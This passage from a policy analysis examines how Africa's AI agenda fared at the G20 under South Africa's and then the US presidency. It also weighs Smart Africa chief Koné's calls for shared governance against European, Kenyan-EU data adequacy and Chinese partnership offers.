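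G20 leaders took up the Initiative in Johannesburg on 22 and 23 November. They "welcomed" its launch, which the task force had only "acknowledged", but they weakened the main promise. In their declaration, they changed the task force's "We will promote access to computing power in African countries" to "We encourage the promotion of access", which leaves open who would promote it.

### Who pays

In the AI section of the declaration, leaders encouraged "voluntary contributions of technical and financial resources" but required no government to pay and named no sum. Germany sent an official to the Cape Town conference. Its development ministry welcomed the outcome and expressed strong interest in other members' commitments, according to BMZ's *AI for Africa Conference 2025* (2025), but announced no money there. After the Johannesburg summit, TechCabal's *Africa at the centre* still asked who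 would run the Initiative and whether it would attract real funding.

Two other outcomes are easy to confuse with it. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, set up a facility that advises governments on writing AI policies but does not provide computing power. The G20's business forum announced a $100 million fund for African start-ups, but iAfrica reported that the organisers were still looking for anchor investors and that the fund was not yet open for applications. The fund also covers financial technology, health, education and farming, so only part of the money would go to AI.

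### Whose seat it is

Koné does not appear to have commented publicly on South Africa's G20 presidency or on the AI for Africa Initiative. In the two Cape Town statements, the South African chair thanked organisations including the ITU, the African Development Bank and Research ICT Africa by name, but not Smart Africa.

The AU itself argued for an African say. In *Keynote Statement*, a speech to the Cape Town conference, Selma Malika Haddadi, deputy head of the AU's Commission, said that the AU's place at the G20 "is not courtesy" and made it responsible for "co-authoring outcomes". She said Africans were no longer willing to be only consumers of AI designed elsewhere. Koné's argument is very close to this, but Haddadi represented a G20 member and he does not. Smart Africa's nearest link to the G20 is Lerato Mataboge, the AU's infrastructure commissioner, whose post carries a seat on the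 alliance's board.

### The handover to the United States

The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit and did not sign the declaration, as The Journal's *Takeaways from the first G20 summit in Africa* reported. A few days later, the United States took over the presidency. It cut the G20's work to four working groups and three themes, including "removing regulatory burdens", according to the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto. It assigned AI to the innovation working group.

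Washington also shut South Africa out of the year's meetings. The guest list for the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December omits it and adds Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). Only the AU now represents Africa in the group. It has been working privately with South African officials and held a retreat in Equatorial Guinea in April to agree on positions, but it does not seem to have published the plan it drew up there, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Has the AU successfully taken Africa's G20 baton from South Africa?* (2026).

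*How the African Union Is Navigating the United States' G20 Presidency* (Alfaro-Pelico, 2026) reports that the AU tried to move the innovation group's debate from speeding up technology to helping countries absorb it. The AU said that AI in African clinics and farms needs stable electricity, affordable internet, local data and tests in many languages before it needs the best models. It also asked for technical standards that small firms can meet, because standards fixed too early could shut developing countries out of digital supply chains.

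The American hosts, by contrast, planned to ask the other members not to create any new institutions for governing AI, according to The Next Web's *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026). On 2 September, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, the G20's innovation ministers adopted the "Carolina Principles", which favour existing rules for each sector over new requirements for AI. MeriTalk, a US news site on government technology, described the ministers' statement as a consensus, so the AU presumably accepted it. The statement's six headings include technical standards but not Africa.

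This outcome is awkward for Koné's position. The Carolina Principles are very far from the "rigid regulation" he has said he does not want, but if governments build no new bodies to govern AI, there are fewer places where Africa could help write the rules.

The AU kept its G20 seat after the handover to the United States, but most of South Africa's AI agenda did not carry over. The AI for Africa Initiative could in principle continue, since the AU helped create it and it does not need the United States as chair, but it still depends on donations.

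G20 members can affect the outcome of a meeting by objecting. At a finance meeting around the same time as Chapel Hill, China withheld its support from four paragraphs, and the hosts had to issue a chair's statement instead of a joint communiqué. The AU accepted the whole text, including a passage welcoming the "successful streamlining" of the agenda, which had removed most of South Africa's development priorities. The Institute for Security Studies thinks the AU may be waiting for Britain to take over the presidency in 2027, and warns that a year of silence could set the standard for what Africa can expect from the G20.

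Alfaro-Pelico puts more of the blame on staffing. The AU has positions, he argues, but too few experts to defend them line by line in several working groups at once. He wants the AU to make its G20 coordination unit permanent and bring in staff from national finance ministries. Smart Africa has already compared the continent's national AI strategies, so it could supply some of the expertise on AI, but the AU would have to ask for it.

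## Partnerships with Europe and China

Koné explained what he wants from foreign partners in *The old Africa does not exist anymore*, a joint interview with Anna Sophie Herken, a managing director of the German development agency GIZ. The GIZ interview is undated, but Herken refers to the end of 2026 as still ahead and to data negotiations with Kenya, which finished in November 2026, as still under way. Koné also discussed the single digital market and sovereignty in *Writing Our Own History*, a talk at the re:publica conference in Berlin on 19 May 2026, so the interview may date from around then.

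Koné's terms for partnership were "co-creation, co-investment, shared governance", with neither side setting conditions for the other. He said Africa "is not looking for a single patron" and is building relationships with several partners.

Koné did not define these terms. Shared governance is the most demanding of them, because a partner can consult African engineers and accept African money while still making all the decisions. A fair test of whether governance is shared is who can change the rules once a project is running, and what an African government can do if it disagrees.

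### A market of 1.1 billion people

Koné hopes to get such terms through the single African digital market that Smart Africa wants by 2030. In that market, a digital identity from one country would work in another, national systems would exchange data securely, and companies could operate across borders. "Our markets are individually too small," Koné said, but together Smart Africa's members have more than 1.1 billion people. A cloud company that dislikes Benin's rules can give up a market of about 15 million people, but it would be much more reluctant to leave the whole alliance. The EU gets much of its influence over technology companies from the size of its market.

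Smart Africa has had the 2030 goal since 2013, according to *Africa's Future Depends on Digital Technology* (Nourou, 2024). Koné's main evidence of progress is a pilot in which Rwanda, Ghana and Benin recognise one another's digital identities. When he called the 2030 date "entirely realistic", the interviewer objected that the pilot covered only three of more than 50 countries. Koné replied that 18 more were joining, and that regional blocs such as the East African Community and the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) would integrate first, before Smart Africa brought them together.

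That is a decent answer on identity. Twenty-one countries would be half of the alliance's members, and the pilot already includes countries from both blocs. But Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left ECOWAS in January 2025. Recognising a neighbour's identity card also falls well short of creating a common market. It doesn't give the countries the same data rules or give anyone the authority to bargain for them.

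Herken pointed to Europe's experience as encouragement. The EU negotiated its latest digital identity law for years before adopting it in 2024, and every member state must offer its citizens a digital wallet by the end of 2026. Banks and telecoms companies will have to accept the wallet soon afterwards. "Once the foundations are in place, integration accelerates faster than people expect," she said. But the EU laid those foundations by passing a binding law, which Smart Africa can't do.

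### Time on European computers

Europe has its own reasons to want African partners. Herken noted that Europe has only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies. In April 2026, Morocco and the EU signed a set of AI deals to create a "third voice" beside America and China, according to African Business' *Morocco and EU sign deals to become “third voice” in global AI* (2026). Europe's need for partners should give African governments more leverage than they would have with a donor that needed nothing from them.

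Europe's first offer is computing power. The EU's AI Factories are centres built around public supercomputers, where researchers and companies can train models and get expert help. Herken said African partners could use them "under clear, transparent conditions" while Europe also supported new data centres in Africa.

The ordinary conditions exclude most Africans. The call for scientific users accepts applicants from EU member states and from countries associated with Horizon 2020, a former EU research programme, according to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *FAQs AI Factories*. According to slides from the ADR Association (2025), countries associated with two newer EU programmes are also eligible, and a panel of EuroHPC's experts judges the largest requests. Tunisia has associated status, but most African countries do not. A university in Kigali would presumably need a European partner or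 a special arrangement.

EuroHPC belongs to the EU and the countries that take part in it, none of them African, so African countries have no share in its governance. Its stated purpose is to make Europe "a global leader in supercomputing", which is reasonable for a body that European taxpayers fund.

Kenya has got somewhat further. At talks in Brussels on 23 and 24 November 2026, it agreed with the EU on AI Factories partnerships that will concentrate on language diversity and agriculture, according to the European Commission's *EU and Kenya hold successful digital dialogue*. Koné talks about these two uses more than most others, so this looks more like co-creation. The two sides also agreed to "explore" an open-access computing facility for Kenyan start-ups, small companies and research institutes. The announcement gives no budget for the facility and does not say who would run it, which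 Kenya should decide before anyone buys the chips.

### Open language data

FAIR Forward, a GIZ project, supports open datasets and open-source language models. Herken argues that this lets African developers choose between building on a company's platform and on something free that they can adapt.

This offer does best on control because developers can keep using a Kinyarwanda or Twi dataset published under an open licence, even if Germany ends its support, and they don't need a vote on GIZ's board to do so. GIZ still chooses which projects to fund, so the African side doesn't fully share in the governance.

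However, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek can generally train on open data too, and they have far more computing power. Open datasets help bring African languages into AI systems, as Koné wants, but they conflict with his aim of keeping African data in Africa.

### Europe's judgement of Kenyan law

The third offer concerns personal data, such as customer and medical records. In an "adequacy decision", the European Commission judges whether another country's law protects such data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own (Newman, 2025, *Kenya nears EU data protection 'adequacy' decision, official says*). The EU's standard is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law.

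The European Commission proposes an adequacy decision, the EU's data protection board gives an opinion, representatives of the member states approve the decision, and the Commission adopts it. Personal data can then go from the EU to the country it covers without further safeguards, according to the Commission's *Adequacy decisions*. The Commission reviews these decisions periodically and can amend or withdraw them.

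The EU and Kenya began talks on a data adequacy deal in 2024 and concluded them on 16 November 2026. According to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026), the arrangement should help Kenyan firms in outsourcing, finance, research and digital technology by making it easier for them to handle Europeans' data. Neither side has formally adopted its decision yet. The EU and Brazil took about four months to complete that stage, from September 2025 to January 2026 (Kanstinger, 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*). At that pace, Kenya would become the first African country with such an arrangement in spring 2027.

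On paper, the arrangement resembles Koné's partnership of equals, because Kenya will also judge whether European law is good enough for Kenyans' data. But Kenya is unlikely to find EU law inadequate, because it modelled its own 2019 data protection law on the EU's, as Smith notes in *Confidentially Speaking*. Kenya's data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, said that the Kenyan law "largely mirrors the GDPR", according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Commission and Kenya close to agreeing a mutual adequacy agreement*.

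Europe set the standard but didn't force it on Kenya, which passed its data protection law five years before the adequacy talks began. Such a law also protects Kenyans from careless companies and, if the regulator is independent, from their own government. Kenya loses freedom later, because if it wants to relax its rules so that local companies can train AI on health records, it will have to consider whether Brussels might withdraw the adequacy decision.

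Two consequences are awkward for Koné. A mutual arrangement would let Kenyans' data flow to Europe more easily, which is the opposite of keeping African data in Africa. The EU also considers where data may be sent next, so a company in Nairobi could not freely pass Europeans' records to Kampala. Until Uganda got its own EU decision, an African digital market would have an internal border for that data.

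Smith reports that Brussels wants Kenya to be the first of a group of African states, which would make it easier to create a single African digital market. If the others follow, Africa could get common data rules sooner than by drafting its own, but the rules would be largely European.

### One country at a time

The EU has an agreement with Smart Africa as a body on digital networks, online government services and AI, according to EEAS's *Global Gateway*. Herken writes in *Turning ambition into action* that the EU promises Africa more than €150 billion through Global Gateway, its overseas investment programme, for infrastructure of all kinds.

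The more specific deals are with single countries. Kenya and Morocco each have a "digital dialogue" with the EU. Kenya's now includes work on making its digital identity system compatible with the EU's wallet, while Smart Africa is trying to make African identity systems compatible with one another. Kenya could do both if the technical standards match. Otherwise it will have to decide which to put first, and Europe's offer of investment could influence that decision.

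France's approach has a similar problem. *Round table on AI and digital*, the programme for a session at the France–Africa summit Africa Forward, described Africa as an "active co-designer" of AI and listed several African presidents as speakers, but not Koné. France was then to take the joint positions to the G7, which has no African member.

### Germany as partner and host

Germany's development ministry, BMZ, is a partner of Smart Africa, and it hosted the Internet Governance Forum session where Koné spoke on 26 June 2025. The Internet Governance Forum's *WS #214 AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025) lists a BMZ official as the first organiser and Koné as one of the others. Germany also helps to fund the secretariat, so Koné has a practical reason to be polite about German projects. In the GIZ interview, he didn't apply his own test to any of the offers Herken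 described.

This doesn't show that Germany tells Koné what to say. He makes much the same argument elsewhere, including to Chinese audiences. BMZ's session also featured Neema Iyer, who urged civil society to find out "who is funding what" in African AI and which foreign interests shape the agenda. A case where Koné publicly turned down or criticised a German offer would be better evidence of his independence.

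German influence on national policy may matter more than who organised a panel, because whoever helps to write a strategy influences what the government will later ask for, and from whom. Mauritania's envoy, Matchiane Soueid Ahmed, told the session that her country had developed its AI strategy with support from BMZ and GIZ. A South African official, Mlindi Mashologu, said that GIZ had worked on an assessment of his country's readiness for AI. He also complained that such assessments too often import their benchmarks "wholesale" from abroad.

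### Three models of AI

At the same session, Koné contrasted three approaches to AI. He said that in North America everything is based on the private sector, that a second model is based on government control, and that Africa wants a "user-centric approach".

It is unclear whose model the second one is. The Internet Governance Forum's captions give only "When you look, it's based on control of government", and Digital Watch's transcript doesn't name a country either. Koné probably meant China, since he had just mentioned DeepSeek and the contrast is common. For example, *Advancing EU–Africa Digital Partnerships amid Growing Geopolitical Competition* (Tafese, 2025) describes China's strategy in Africa as state-led and America's as driven by the private sector. But Koné had also just referred to "our partners in Europe", so the line can't safely be quoted as a criticism of Beijing.

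The African model needs more explanation than Koné gave it. He linked it to useful AI, African languages and opportunity for the many, but his position on investment is close to the Americans'. "It's private sector-first," he said in *Smart Africa on Harmonizing Connectivity, AI, and Investment for Africa's Digital Future* (Benamara, 2025), with governments providing safeguards and helping to connect people whom companies don't reach. "User-centric" seems to describe whom AI should serve, but not who owns it. It also sounds a lot like the "human-centered development" that Herken calls distinctively European. To make it a separate model, Koné would have to give users some power, such as a right to challenge an AI system's decision or seats on the Africa AI Council.

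### The World Internet Conference

Koné's clearest link with China is through the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. Its founders in 2022 included Alibaba, Tencent, two Chinese internet agencies and GSMA, the global association of mobile operators. No African body was among them. The World Internet Conference (2025) reports that it has cooperated with Smart Africa since August 2024, including on AI governance.

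The organisation gave Koné its Distinguished Contribution Award at its 2025 summit in Wuzhen. In a video address, he said digital sovereignty was "about dignity" and meant that African citizens, governments and start-ups should have "agency over the data, the network and their future". He hoped the conference would link Africa with global innovation networks and promote cooperation on AI ethics.

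Sovereignty has a narrower meaning in Chinese policy than it does for Koné. Security Praxis' *Africa's cyber future between digital agency and external power competition* describes the Chinese version as the state's right to govern the internet inside its borders and keep it under rigid control. Koné's version also includes citizens and start-ups, but a Chinese host could applaud his speech without accepting that part.

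In July 2026, two weeks after the UN's Global Dialogue, Koné took part in the conference's Digital Silk Road forum in Xi'an. The Cairo Review's *The Digital Silk Road and Africa's Connectivity Future* explains that the Digital Silk Road is China's effort to extend its overseas infrastructure programme to technology through state banks, companies and diplomacy. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that Koné went because technology relies on partnership, shared standards and mutual trust. He also said that AI amplifies human potential and does not replace people.

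A state newspaper and the body that gave Koné the prize are unlikely to report criticism of China, so their accounts are weak evidence that he had none. The accounts also don't mention any loan, data centre or contract whose terms could be checked. The award and the forum show a friendly relationship, but not what China gets from it or whether Koné has asked a Chinese partner for shared governance.

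### Several partners or several dependencies

Most African governments were already trying to diversify their digital partners when Soule (2023) studied them. This is sound because a minister with offers from Huawei, Microsoft and a European consortium can compare prices, ask for better terms, and turn to another supplier if one leaves.

Working with several partners reduces dependence only if they can replace one another. A country that gets its mobile network from a Chinese company, its cloud services from an American one and its data law from Europe still depends on one partner in each area, and a quarrel with any of them could do a lot of damage. Africa is already in a somewhat similar position. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, from the University of Oxford, reports that American companies dominate the apps people use, while the Social Science Research Council says Huawei has pledged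 more than $400 million for African data centres and 5G laboratories. The council also cites estimates that Chinese firms fund ten times as much new African power capacity as the United States does. Koné says there is no digital sovereignty without reliable energy, so energy may be the dependency that matters most.

More partners also mean more work for small ministries. In Ecofin Agency's *Africa risks becoming a testing ground, not a builder*, Emmanuel Elolo Agbenonwossi reports finding more than 45 active strategies in Guinea, "each tied to a different donor", some of which contradicted one another. Agbenonwossi still thinks governments should fit their priorities to donors' funding cycles, because few have the money to do otherwise, but admits this is not ideal for sovereignty.

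Koné is right to avoid a single patron, but the number of partners matters less than what governments write into the contracts. A Semafor column argued in May 2026 that a country can let someone else build a road as long as it decides where the road goes. For AI, that would mean African governments specifying which data a system collects, which other systems it must work with, and how they can move their data and models to another supplier. Smart Africa could draft standard clauses on these points for its members to use with Brussels, Beijing and Washington. It could do so well before 2030, without waiting for the single market.
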